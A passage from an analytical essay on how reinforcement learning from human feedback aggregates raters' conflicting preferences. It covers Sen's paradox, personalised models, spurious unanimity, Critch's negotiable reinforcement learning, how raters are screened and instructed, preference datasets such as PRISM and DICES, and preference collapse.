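| Blau: meddling suspends rights | ef, ee or ff | Control over settings only for users who don't meddle |
| Nozick; Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura: rights are moves | fe | Topics on which each user's own choice is final |
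| Sen (1976): people choose which preferences count | fe | A question asking raters which judgments should affect other users |
| Dworkin and Goodin: external preferences don't count | fe | A filter on raters' judgments about other users |

The first two designs are hard to imagine in a product with millions of users. The other three are feasible, and a developer could combine them.

Ordinary comparisons mix private preferences with nosy ones, so neither kind of filter would work unless the comparisons changed. The developer could ask Ann two questions: which response she wants from her own assistant, and whether other users should be able to get the one she rejected. If she says no to the second, it could ask who would be harmed. Raters might still disguise disapproval as concern about harm, so the developer would have to assess claims of harm rather than count them as votes.

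Developers should apply hard limits before aggregation, by removing dangerous instructions from the candidate responses, so that no number of raters can vote them back in. Such a limit can conflict with the Pareto condition, since every rater might prefer a forbidden response to the permitted ones. The developer can still meet the condition among the remaining responses, but has to justify the limit by something other than the raters' preferences, usually the interests of people who aren't raters.

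### A separate model for each user

Giving each user control over some topics is a step toward personalisation. Gârbacea (2026) goes much further in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. She calls personalisation "a genuine Pareto improvement" because it serves users with minority preferences much better without serving anyone else worse.

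This argument is strong in the ten-rater example. If the model answers each group separately, the majority gets A and the minority gets B, for utilities of 10 and 9, compared with 7 and 6 if everyone gets C. Every minority rater does better than under A or C, and no majority rater does worse. Giving everyone A was efficient only because the developer had limited the options to shared responses. Without that limit, separate answers give the highest sum, product and minimum of utilities, so the developer doesn't have to choose between the three.

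Gârbacea also argues that developers can afford personalisation because they don't need to train a whole model for each person. They can store a small set of adjustments to a shared model, or add a description of the user's preferences to the prompt. She cites a system that serves thousands of such adjustments from a single graphics processor, and reports that personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15 to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. That overall gain supports adapting models to individuals, but it doesn't show whether users with unusual preferences benefit.

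She answers the objection that most people are already satisfied by saying that they have never seen the alternative, and that a high average can hide a badly served minority. This is a good answer, because the average would also look fine in a system that always produced A.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) recommends the less ambitious aim of building a family of models, each aligned with a particular group or task. For example, a classroom assistant could avoid speech that its users consider racist. Mishra adds that we can't expect such a model to be aligned on matters that nobody considered in training, such as gender or nationality. Users who agree on one matter may disagree on another, so each group's model still has to aggregate their preferences. If ten yes-or-no questions divided users independently, it would take 1,024 groups for the members of each group to agree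 on all ten.

### Conflicts that personalisation doesn't remove

Separate answers work so well for the ten raters because none of them cares what the others receive, but Ann and Ben do care. If they start with a shared filter, personalisation moves them from ff to fe, which takes Ann from her first choice to her third. If they start with a shared explicit setting, the move to fe takes Ben from his first choice to his third. Neither change is a Pareto improvement, and both people would still prefer ef to fe. To call personalisation an improvement here, a developer must first decide that their nosy preferences shouldn't count. That may well be right, but it is itself one of the answers to Sen's paradox, so personalisation doesn't avoid the question.

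Personalisation can't resolve effects on third parties either. The harsh reviewer's assistant may suit the reviewer perfectly, but the authors being reviewed can't change its settings. The original problem also returns when several people share one output, such as a summary an assistant posts to a whole team.

A personalised model still needs a default for new users, because it has to respond before it has any information about them, and a default fitted to pooled data will favour the majority. In the ten-rater example, minority users would get A until the model learned their preferences. Gârbacea treats new users as an engineering problem that researchers are working on. Some of the methods she describes also split the reward into a personal part and a universal part. The developer has to fit the universal part to everyone's judgments, so aggregation still affects minorities there.

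A bad default can perpetuate itself. The Stanford chapter describes a loop in which people who get poor help use the assistant less, provide less data and then get even worse help. In its simple model, one group starts with help that is 10% better, and the advantage compounds each round. With an exponent of 1.2, which the chapter assumes for illustration rather than measures, the gap grows to about 80% after ten rounds. The loop is plausible wherever a model learns from use.

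Learning from behaviour also risks mistaking people's circumstances for their preferences. The chapter compares a professor with time to spare, who writes 800-word reviews, with a postdoc who writes 400 words at midnight after a long week. The postdoc may be just as expert and might prefer to write more, but an assistant that imitates past reviews would treat the shorter length as a preference.

### Narrower views and the limits of adaptation

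Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation could be harmful even if it works and every user gets the answers they like. An assistant that learns someone's opinions may keep confirming them, and because it also selects and summarises information, it could narrow what a person sees more than a recommendation feed does. People usually revise their values when they meet something uncomfortable or new. If an assistant removes these encounters, its users may keep their present values only because nothing challenges them. A company could also use what it knows about users to shift their preferences in a profitable direction, then cite those preferences as proof that it is serving users well.

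Shared models have the opposite problem. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She concludes that neither pure aggregation nor unlimited personalisation is safe for public debate.

Her proposal is bounded personalisation, with three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
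| Adapt with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties |

The safeguards include letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and showing them a range of viewpoints even when they prefer one. Gârbacea notes that many people don't want to be trapped in a bubble, so a system could treat exposure to other views as something its users want.

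The outer categories are fairly easy to accept. Few people would defend a model that changes the facts to suit the reader, and almost nobody is harmed when someone else gets shorter answers. Raters disagree most sharply about religion, politics and explicit material, which fall in the middle category. Ann's and Ben's settings belong there too, but that doesn't settle whether Ben's choice should be final.

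Someone therefore has to decide which topics users may settle for themselves. Gârbacea suggests transparent deliberation and rules that people can contest. If the developer asked the ten raters to decide, the seven majority raters would gain nothing for themselves by imposing A on everyone, since they would get A anyway. Any votes they cast to impose it would come from concern about third parties or from nosy preferences. A developer who counts those votes without asking why they were cast could still impose A on the minority.

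## Agreement that should not settle the matter

Raters' reasons matter even when they all vote the same way. Raters can agree because their disagreements happen to cancel out, or because nobody asked the person who would have objected. In both cases, the Pareto condition requires the developer to follow the unanimous preference.

### Two raters and an operation

Suppose a patient with a slow-growing tumour asks an assistant whether to have it removed. One response recommends surgery and the other recommends waiting. Two raters compare the responses, each thinking about what they would want as the patient. Rose wants to live as long as she can, and believes that surgery adds years but leaves lasting pain. Sam mainly wants to avoid pain, and believes that surgery relieves pain but shortens life. Both prefer the response that recommends surgery.

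| | Value if surgery adds years but causes pain | Value if surgery relieves pain but shortens life | Believed chance that it adds years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | +2 | −4 | 80% |
| Sam | −4 | +2 | 20% |

Waiting is worth 0 to both. Rose and Sam each expect $0.8\times2-0.2\times4=0.8$ from surgery, but whichever description of surgery is true, one person gains 2 and the other loses 4. If a doctor convinced them that the two descriptions were equally likely, each would expect to lose 1 from surgery, and both would prefer to wait. The developer sees only two votes for surgery, which could equally have come from two raters who agreed about both the medicine and what matters in life.

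In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious. He argues that one person's preference isn't a reason for anyone else to do something. If you would rather read than exercise, that doesn't mean you should, or that the public should pay for more libraries, even if everyone shares your taste. So someone deciding for a group needs a reason to follow its preference, and has to find it in the members' own reasons. A developer can't do this for Rose and Sam. Recommending surgery because it adds years contradicts Sam, and recommending it because it relieves pain contradicts Rose. Mongin assumes that people are rational and can defend their preferences, so his objection isn't that voters are foolish.

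He concludes that unanimity without shared reasons has no authority, which seems too broad. Suppose all ten raters in the earlier example prefer C to D, the majority because C is shorter and the minority because it is kinder. Their reasons differ, but C can be both shorter and kinder, so the developer can follow their preference without rejecting anyone's reason. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) make a better distinction in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but when trade is based on incompatible beliefs, at least one party may be mistaken.

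### A duel both men want

The best-known example comes from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death, although either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. A man who thinks he will win with probability $p$ expects

$$p-5(1-p)=6p-5,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. Their probabilities of winning can't really add up to 170%. If they agreed on the odds, whatever those were, at least one of them would back down.

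Gilboa and colleagues propose applying the Pareto condition only where people's beliefs agree. The group must follow a unanimous judgment about two options if everyone assigns the same probabilities to the possible results of each. A coin toss between responses A and B qualifies, because all the raters know the odds. The duel and the choice between surgery and waiting do not qualify.

They state this restricted condition for cases where everyone is indifferent, and prove that it holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the developer would give each description of surgery a 50% chance and recommend waiting. Like Harsanyi's theorem, this result doesn't guarantee anyone a positive weight.

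Rose and Sam could both object that the developer has overruled them by using a probability neither believes. But Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the two men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that society should forbid it. Similarly, the developer doesn't have to adopt the average belief. Rose and Sam disagree about a medical fact, so the developer can look up the evidence, show it to them and ask them to compare the responses again.

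Agreement about probabilities doesn't always make a shared preference reliable, either. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the restricted condition can require a group to follow a preference that all its members would abandon if they pooled their private information. Suppose an illness has four equally likely causes. One doctor's test rules out the third and fourth, and another doctor's test rules out the second and fourth. Each doctor now gives the first cause a 50% chance. If a treatment gains 3 points for any other cause and loses 2 for the first, both doctors expect it to gain half a point, so the restricted condition requires the group to use it. But the two tests together rule out every cause except the first, for which the treatment is harmful.

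### Why no group can follow every such agreement

A group that follows spurious agreements gradually loses the ability to represent all its members. In the duel, suppose society gives one man a share $a$ of the weight and the other man $1-a$. If the man with share $a$ wins, the weighted total is

$$a-5(1-a)=6a-5.$$

This is positive only if his share of the weight is above 5/6, and the same holds for the other man. If both shares are below 5/6, every possible result of the duel is worse than no duel, so society can't follow the two men's unanimous preference for the duel, whatever it believes about who will win.

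Economists have proved that following every such agreement generally requires giving up much more than following just one. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered groups that combine their members' beliefs in one step and their values in another, then maximise expected utility. They showed that if the combined belief must respect unanimous beliefs and the whole procedure must guarantee Pareto-optimal decisions, the group has to adopt one member's beliefs and ignore everyone else's.

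In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) reached a similar result for the group's preferences as a whole. If members' beliefs and values are sufficiently different, a weak Pareto condition allows only dictatorship. A stronger condition, under which the group must also prefer an option that is better for one member and worse for none, rules out dictatorship too. Other solutions can exist when members' beliefs or values are related in special ways.

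Gilboa and colleagues argue that representing everybody is impossible only if a group must follow spurious agreements. They therefore reject the inference that those who can't represent everybody have no duty to try. They worry that a ruling party might make this inference about minorities, and a developer could make it too.

Letting people withhold judgment doesn't avoid the problem. In their December 2025 paper, Kurata and Nakamura study people who consider a range of probabilities plausible and call one option at least as good as another only if it is at every probability in the range. In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform will give one of them 30 and the other −70, but they don't know which. Each thinks their own chance of getting the 30 could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%. At 80%, each expects $0.8\times30-0.2\times70=10$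 from the reform, so neither calls the status quo at least as good.

A society that weighs the politicians equally must rank the status quo above the reform, because their average utility from the reform is −20 whoever wins. It must do so even though none of them calls the status quo better, and it seems natural that society shouldn't either. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if tastes are diverse enough, a society that always follows such joint reservations can count several people's tastes only if those people all hold the same single probability. Otherwise one person's tastes decide everything, even if everybody considers the same range of probabilities plausible. Kurata and Nakamura suggest following joint reservations only where people's tastes don't conflict. For a developer, this means that two raters may both answer "can't say" and agree on nothing else.

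### An efficient policy that settles bets

The other option is to keep the Pareto condition and accept its consequences. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked how a machine should act if its owners have different beliefs and want a policy that is efficient by their own estimates when they choose it. In this setting, the machine carries out agreements like the duel as contracts.

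*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, but neither cares about the colour. An even split gives each of them 20. Under a bet that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, each expects $0.9\times30=27$. If the robot instead maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights, at least one of them expects less than 27.

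The efficient policy changes the weights instead. Let $o$ be everything the machine has observed so far, and let $P_j(o)$ be the probability that party $j$ gave to those observations in advance, given the machine's own actions. An efficient machine maximises

$$w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[u_1\mid o]+w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[u_2\mid o],$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the starting weights and $E_j$ is an expectation based on party $j$'s beliefs. Each observation therefore shifts weight toward the party that considered it more likely. If the parties have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and the weights stay fixed.

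In the proof, a hypothetical hidden coin decides whose beliefs are true and whose utilities matter, with the starting weights as its odds. An efficient machine acts as if each observation were evidence about how the coin landed. It avoids the impossibility of combining beliefs and values separately because it never forms one combined belief for the group.

Suppose the majority and minority in the ten-rater example jointly control a model and start with equal weights as groups, so the model gives C at first. Every month, the majority thinks there is an 80% chance that the number of people using AI assistants will rise that month, while the minority thinks the chance is 20%. Neither group cares about the number itself.

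Before the first month, someone proposes that the model give A after a rise and B after a fall. The majority expects $0.8\times10+0.2\times2=8.4$, compared with 7 from C. The minority expects $0.2\times1+0.8\times9=7.4$, compared with 6. Both groups accept and agree that the weights will keep following the record in later months. The number then rises five months in a row.

| Rises so far | Majority's weight to minority's | Minority's share | Response | Minority's utility |
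|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | C | 6 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% | A | 1 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 6% | A | 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% | A | 1 |

Each rise multiplies the majority's weight relative to the minority's by four, because the majority considered a rise four times as likely. After five rises, the model would keep giving A through four falls in a row. The minority has lost almost all its influence over the responses because it was wrong about something unrelated to them. Even if the true chance of a rise were 60%, the minority's weight would shrink toward zero in the long run, because the majority's forecast, though wrong, would still be closer than the minority's.

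Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple machine of this kind, which moved across a simulated frozen lake with two possible goals. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of slipping. When every move succeeded, the machine headed for goal 2 at first, then turned toward goal 1 after eight successes. On a slippery lake, it slipped on its first move. The party that wanted goal 1 had considered this impossible, so that party's weight fell to zero, and no later observation could restore it.

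Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party would expect at each point in these runs. The party that wanted goal 2 stayed optimistic until the machine turned, when its expectations fell sharply. They note that parties in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell similarly caution that contracts work only if the parties still honour them after the bets have been settled.

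### Does agreeing beforehand answer the complaint?

The minority in the five-month example did agree, and that matters. It knew the rule and what the majority believed, and expected to gain 1.4 points in the first month alone. If the number had fallen five times in a row, the minority would have kept B and the majority would have had the complaint. Someone who takes a fair bet and loses can't object just because they lost. Critch also shows that the parties would lose something by dropping these shifts in weight, because they would forgo a bet that both sides wanted.

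But the minority agreed because it gave five straight rises a chance of only 1 in 3,125. This weakens the agreement under a condition proposed by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, who endorse a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for every party. In the first month, the bet beats C for the majority only if the chance of a rise is above 62.5%, and for the minority only if it is below 37.5%. No single probability satisfies both, so one group must have been mistaken. That group wanted the bet, but its consent doesn't show that the policy served its interests.

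The policy also reduces a group's influence over matters of value when the group makes a factual mistake. A group with less access to good information will tend to predict less well, and an efficient machine will then give its wishes less weight. That may be acceptable between two companies that have lawyers and forecasters, but it is hard to defend when the group is a religious or linguistic minority that will depend on the model for years, particularly if the people who lose influence include users who weren't there to agree.

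Efficiency doesn't guarantee that the bet was attractive to both sides. Critch notes that a machine serving only one party is also Pareto-optimal, and that his result doesn't account for what each party could get by refusing to cooperate. He also assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and have decided not to revise their own. He leaves open whether they would report their beliefs honestly.

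Raters in ordinary training are far from meeting these conditions. They compare responses without negotiating a policy, and nobody asks what they predict or how much influence they would stake on it. So a developer can't appeal to their prior consent to justify a minority's loss of influence. A developer that did offer such a contract could limit the damage by guaranteeing each group a minimum weight, however its predictions turn out. The resulting policy might not be efficient by the parties' own estimates, because the minimum would rule out some bets they wanted. That seems a small loss, given how unreliable those estimates are when they conflict.

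### The people nobody asked

Even a well-informed and unanimous panel speaks only for its members. The version of the Pareto condition that Dai and Fleisig propose therefore covers a whole population $\mathcal V$, not just the raters. They give each person a set of weights $\theta_i$ on the features of a response, and they choose a margin $\varepsilon$ below which preferences don't matter. If everyone in the population prefers $a$ to $a'$ by more than the margin, the model's scores $f$ must do the same:

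$$\langle\theta_i,a-a'\rangle>\varepsilon\ \text{ for everyone in } \mathcal V\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(a)-f(a')>\varepsilon.$$

In the ten-rater example, all ten raters prefer C to D by one point. If they were the whole population and the margin were half a point, C's score would have to exceed D's by more than half a point. Now suppose the population includes an eleventh person, who wasn't a rater and who gets 4 from C and 5 from D. The preference for C is no longer unanimous, so the condition permits either ranking. Even an eleventh person who preferred C by 0.3 would have the same effect, because 0.3 is less than the margin.

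The newcomer also makes D efficient. Switching from D to C would hurt the newcomer, switching to A would hurt the minority, and switching to B would hurt the majority. All four responses are now efficient, so efficiency no longer rules any of them out. A developer can still prefer C to D because its sum of utilities is higher, 71 to 62, but can no longer defend that choice by pointing out that nobody would be worse off than under D.

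Adding people can only remove unanimous preferences, so the Pareto condition gives a developer the most guidance when there is only one rater, because every strict preference is then unanimous.

A small panel can't establish unanimity in a large population. If ten randomly chosen raters all prefer one response, about a quarter of the population could still prefer the other, at the usual 95% confidence level. With forty raters, the figure falls to about 7%. Getting it to zero would require asking everyone. These calculations also assume random selection, which isn't how developers usually hire raters.

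### Selecting and instructing raters

A developer can also create unanimity by choosing who stays on the panel. Suppose the developer tests the ten raters by asking them to compare A with C, treats A as the correct answer, and dismisses everyone who picks C. The seven majority raters who remain have identical rankings, so they agree on all six pairs. A is now the only efficient response because every remaining rater ranks it first. The developer could truthfully report that C is inefficient according to the panel, although three of the original ten raters preferred it to A.

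Real screening tests are less crude, but they can have a similar effect. Suppose applicants must match the developer's answers on at least four of five test questions. If majority applicants match each answer 90% of the time and minority applicants 60% of the time, about 92% of the majority and 34% of the minority will pass. A minority that made up 30% of applicants would then make up about 14% of the panel. The developer may have meant only to exclude careless workers. A test with factual questions might do that fairly, but a test about taste or values can't distinguish carelessness from disagreement.

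Written instructions can produce agreement without removing any raters. If ten raters have instructions to prefer the response with more sources, all ten may choose it, including three who find it tedious, because they agree about what the instructions require. Mongin describes an election in which everyone votes for the same candidate, though some do so strategically and prefer another. The vote can still authorise the winner to take office, but the Pareto condition doesn't apply, because the voters' preferences weren't unanimous. Raters who follow instructions may likewise have good reason to choose a response they don't prefer, and their choices show that the instructions were clear.

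When instructions are vague, raters may fill the gaps with a habit they all share. Dai and Fleisig suggest that incomplete directions, poor incentives and cognitive biases may be more common than deliberate manipulation by raters, and they mention research on preferences for long or flattering responses. If all ten raters take length as a sign of accuracy, they will agree on the longer of two medical answers even when it contains more errors. Restricting the Pareto condition to shared beliefs doesn't help here, because the raters share a false belief.

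A developer can check how much of the agreement comes from the instructions by giving them to only half the raters, chosen at random, and asking the rest which response they would want for themselves. To check the effect of screening, the developer would also need to keep the answers of applicants who failed the screening test. If those applicants mostly preferred the other response, the panel's unanimity reflects the developer's hiring decisions.

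## How often raters agree, and what minority raters lose

The Pareto condition settles very little if raters are almost never unanimous. Any two of InstructGPT's contractors agreed about a pair of responses only 72.6% of the time, which limits how often a larger group can be unanimous. If ten raters drawn at random from such a pool judged every pair, all ten would agree on between 17% and about 45% of pairs. The low end applies if every pair splits the pool in the same proportion, about 84 to 16, and the high end applies if the pool is united on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

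For ten such contractors, the condition might settle between about 17% and 45% of all pairs. With a thousand raters, the lower limit falls to almost zero, while the upper limit stays at 45%. Narrowing that range requires many people to judge the same responses, which developers seldom pay for.

### Several acceptable responses, one winner

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for a weaker kind of agreement by asking 20 Malaysian participants which responses were acceptable rather than which was best. The 107 prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language policy and working life. Three language models each answered every prompt. For each prompt, three participants judged all three responses, accepting as many as they liked and giving a short reason for each verdict.

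The participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), more than one response was accepted by at least two of the three participants. Across all prompts, 232 responses met that threshold. A method that keeps only the most widely accepted response to each prompt would keep 106 of them and discard the other 126.

Some discarded responses clearly had value. For one prompt about a village proverb, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice about local culture, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation, not an insult. Keeping one winner also distorted the comparison between models. DeepSeek's responses won 57 prompts and GPT-5-Nano's won 36, although participants accepted slightly more of GPT-5-Nano's responses, 220 against 212. Tie-breaking may explain part of this mismatch, because 44 prompts had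 no unique winner.

The 79% figure reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and doesn't show that they share values. If every participant had accepted responses at random 65% of the time, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses that a majority accepted. The written reasons are better evidence, but they illustrate only selected cases.

Chua and colleagues found that on 23 prompts (21%), all three participants accepted at least two of the same responses, close to the roughly 18% that random acceptance would produce. The Pareto condition doesn't rank two responses that everyone accepts, because acceptance doesn't show which one people prefer. But a developer can choose either without giving any participant a response they reject.

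When raters must pick one response, their choices don't show whether they would also have accepted another. In 70% of the cases in *Hidden Consensus*, a participant accepted more than one response. If three raters found two responses equally good and each had to pick one at random, they would all pick the same one a quarter of the time and appear to prefer it unanimously.

Chua and colleagues assigned participants to prompts at random, so three people from elsewhere may have judged a prompt about Sabah, a state on Borneo. The researchers think 79% is probably an underestimate for this reason. It could also be an overestimate, because outsiders may accept a response that somebody from Sabah would find offensive. The researchers didn't train a model, so they measured what feedback is discarded when a single winner is chosen, but not what users eventually lose.

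### Datasets that record who answered

Studying disagreement between groups requires knowing who gave each rating, and few public preference datasets include that. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers often asked them to raise something controversial or important to them. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from 1 to 100. The dataset links those ratings to each person's background and stated values. Its participants are still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

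PRISM participants agreed much more about some qualities than others. On average, they rated the importance of a model being factual, fluent or helpful at 86 to 89 out of 100. Their average for whether a model should reflect their values was 54, and the answers varied widely. Participants also preferred different answers when they asked matching questions. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants opened with some version of "Does God exist?"

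PRISM covers many topics but rarely has many people rate the same answer. In *DICES Dataset*, by contrast, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) focus on data in which 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation, which makes unanimity look more common than it is.

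Whether one group of raters agrees more than another depends on how agreement is measured. Latino raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on a standard reliability score, but white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least when the measure was the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. A developer who reports that a group "agrees" should therefore specify the measure.

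Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, including some who gave every conversation the same label. Those raters were probably careless, but the same filter would also remove someone who sincerely held a permissive view of safety.

### Noise, misreading or different values

If a minority's preferences are random clicks, the minority can't lose much from training that ignores them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested whether individual raters scored consistently. They found 683 cases in PRISM in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

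In 44 of those 136 cases, the prompt, answer and model were the same, so differences in wording can't explain the change in rating. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this kind of change to having no opinion. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. They attribute this kind to forming an opinion on the spot, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as having no opinion, 14 as forming one on the spot, four as misreading or confusion, and one as a real preference that was still unsettled.

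The 44 cases include only ratings that had changed, so these proportions don't show that most ratings are empty. The classification also depends partly on which content the researchers thought people could have opinions about. They treated greetings as content nobody has views about, so every inconsistent rating of a greeting falls into the first category.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, raters who were more consistent than average gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filters for reliability may therefore also remove permissive views.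 Demographic and ideological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so the filter didn't simply remove one social group.

Repeating a question can't detect every problem. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. Both will answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a conflict of values even if they would agree once someone explained the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend different tests for different causes:

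| Cause of disagreement | How to detect it | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | The same rater changes their answer to an identical question | Discard the answer or give it less weight |
| Sensitivity to wording | The rater changes their answer when the question is reworded | Ask better questions |
| Different readings of the instructions | Interviews, or comparisons across several related questions | Clarify the instructions |
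| Different values | Answers stay stable, and raters understand the question in the same way | Aggregate the preferences or personalise the model |

Only the last row creates the problem that fairness rules address. In *Hidden Consensus*, participants' written reasons give some evidence of how they understood the prompts, but nobody judged the same response twice. PRISM has some repeated ratings, but it deliberately gave people no shared definition of a good answer so that they would apply their own. Neither design can show precisely what share of disagreement comes from values.

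### What reward models miss

Comparing a reward model's accuracy across groups of raters is a natural way to measure who loses. *PEBS* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pooled PRISM ratings and tested on 278 people whose ratings it had never seen. It predicted their choices correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors must come from inconsistent raters and some from the model itself, so combining different tastes doesn't explain the whole 36% error rate.

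That average could also hide a large gap between groups. A reward model that was right 68% of the time for four fifths of the raters and 48% of the time for the rest would still be 64% accurate overall. In the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, the reward model trained on lopsided data did worse than guessing for the simulated minority.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models ranked the groups similarly from best to worst matched, so a group that matched one model poorly tended to match the others poorly too. The average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.3 for ethnic groups.

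The models best matched the opinions of Southerners with less formal education, and did worse with some religious groups and people with strong political views. Gârbacea cites earlier research in which language models more closely reflected the opinions of liberal, educated and Western people. The two results involve different models and methods, but they are a reason not to assume that the same groups lose at every stage of training.

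Elle's measure is limited as evidence of harm because matching a group's survey answers is not the same as predicting which response its members would choose. A reward model that scores every answer nearly the same would also appear to match a divided group well. On PRISM, the match varied more between reward models than between demographic groups, with overall scores from 0.73 to 0.93 out of 1. Switching models could therefore help many groups at once, though their relative positions might not change.

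A group's size doesn't determine how badly it does. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tests training methods on comparisons collected by Anthropic, with minorities of 1% and 10%. The minority had a higher average reward than the majority, so if the two groups' rewards share a scale, a rule that helps the worst-off group would favour the majority. But the minority did worse by win rate. With a 1% minority, the paper's own method won 34% of comparisons when judged by the minority's preferences and 43% when judged by the majority's. MaxMin-RLHF won 33% when judged by the minority's preferences.

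Many experiments of this kind simulate the raters. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), for example, uses 60 artificial raters in three groups of 20. The groups prefer concise, detailed and technical answers respectively, and each rater follows the group's preference 80 to 85% of the time. Because the researchers know exactly what each group wants, they can isolate the effect of combining preferences. Real groups overlap and their members disagree, so real minorities may lose quite different amounts than simulated ones.

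### Preference collapse

A language model can come to favour one type of preference and ignore the minority's, even when the reward model used to train it captures the raters' split exactly. Researchers call this preference collapse. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) credits the observation to Xiao and others.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the effect for two responses. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$ to $y'$. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when $y$ leads by $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. If the starting model produces both equally often, putting this lead into the formula for the trained model gives

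$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{\beta}.$$

When $\beta=1$, the model produces each response in proportion to its support. The paper gives 10 and 100 as typical powers, and at those values the minority's response nearly disappears:

| Raters who prefer $y$ | Model produces $y$ when $\beta=1$ | When $\beta=10$ | When $\beta=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.99% |
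| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% |

Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model makes the collapse worse, because a 55% majority then looks unanimous. The collapse can also happen when no values conflict. If raters barely care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, a small difference in popularity can still make the model use the more popular one almost every time.

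The formula describes ideal training, which real models may not fully reach. In the earlier test with Qwen2.5-3B, direct preference optimization removed most, but not all, of the worse-served group's proportional share.

With more than two responses, collapse doesn't always favour the majority. The Borda count, which standard training approximates, favours broadly acceptable responses, so it can choose a compromise over a response that a narrow majority loves and others hate. In the ten-rater example, the model collapses onto A, or onto C if the pool includes the paraphrase of D. The model narrows equally in both cases, so measuring how varied its answers are doesn't show how badly the minority does. Finding that out requires checking which response remains and asking minority raters about it.

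### Does changing who counts help?

In a simulation using PRISM, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew panels from their American sample, let each panel pick the language model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Small panels were more likely to choose poorly. Compared with panels of 100 representative people, panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the whole population better on average but suited non-white people worse.

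Choosing A over C in the ten-rater example also raises the average at the minority's expense. A developer who monitors only average satisfaction would see the all-white panel as an improvement.

No panel could have chosen one model that pleased everybody, since even the most popular model came first only about 45% of the time when participants compared up to four answers. But Kirk and colleagues were choosing among finished models, so their experiment doesn't show how a different panel would change training.

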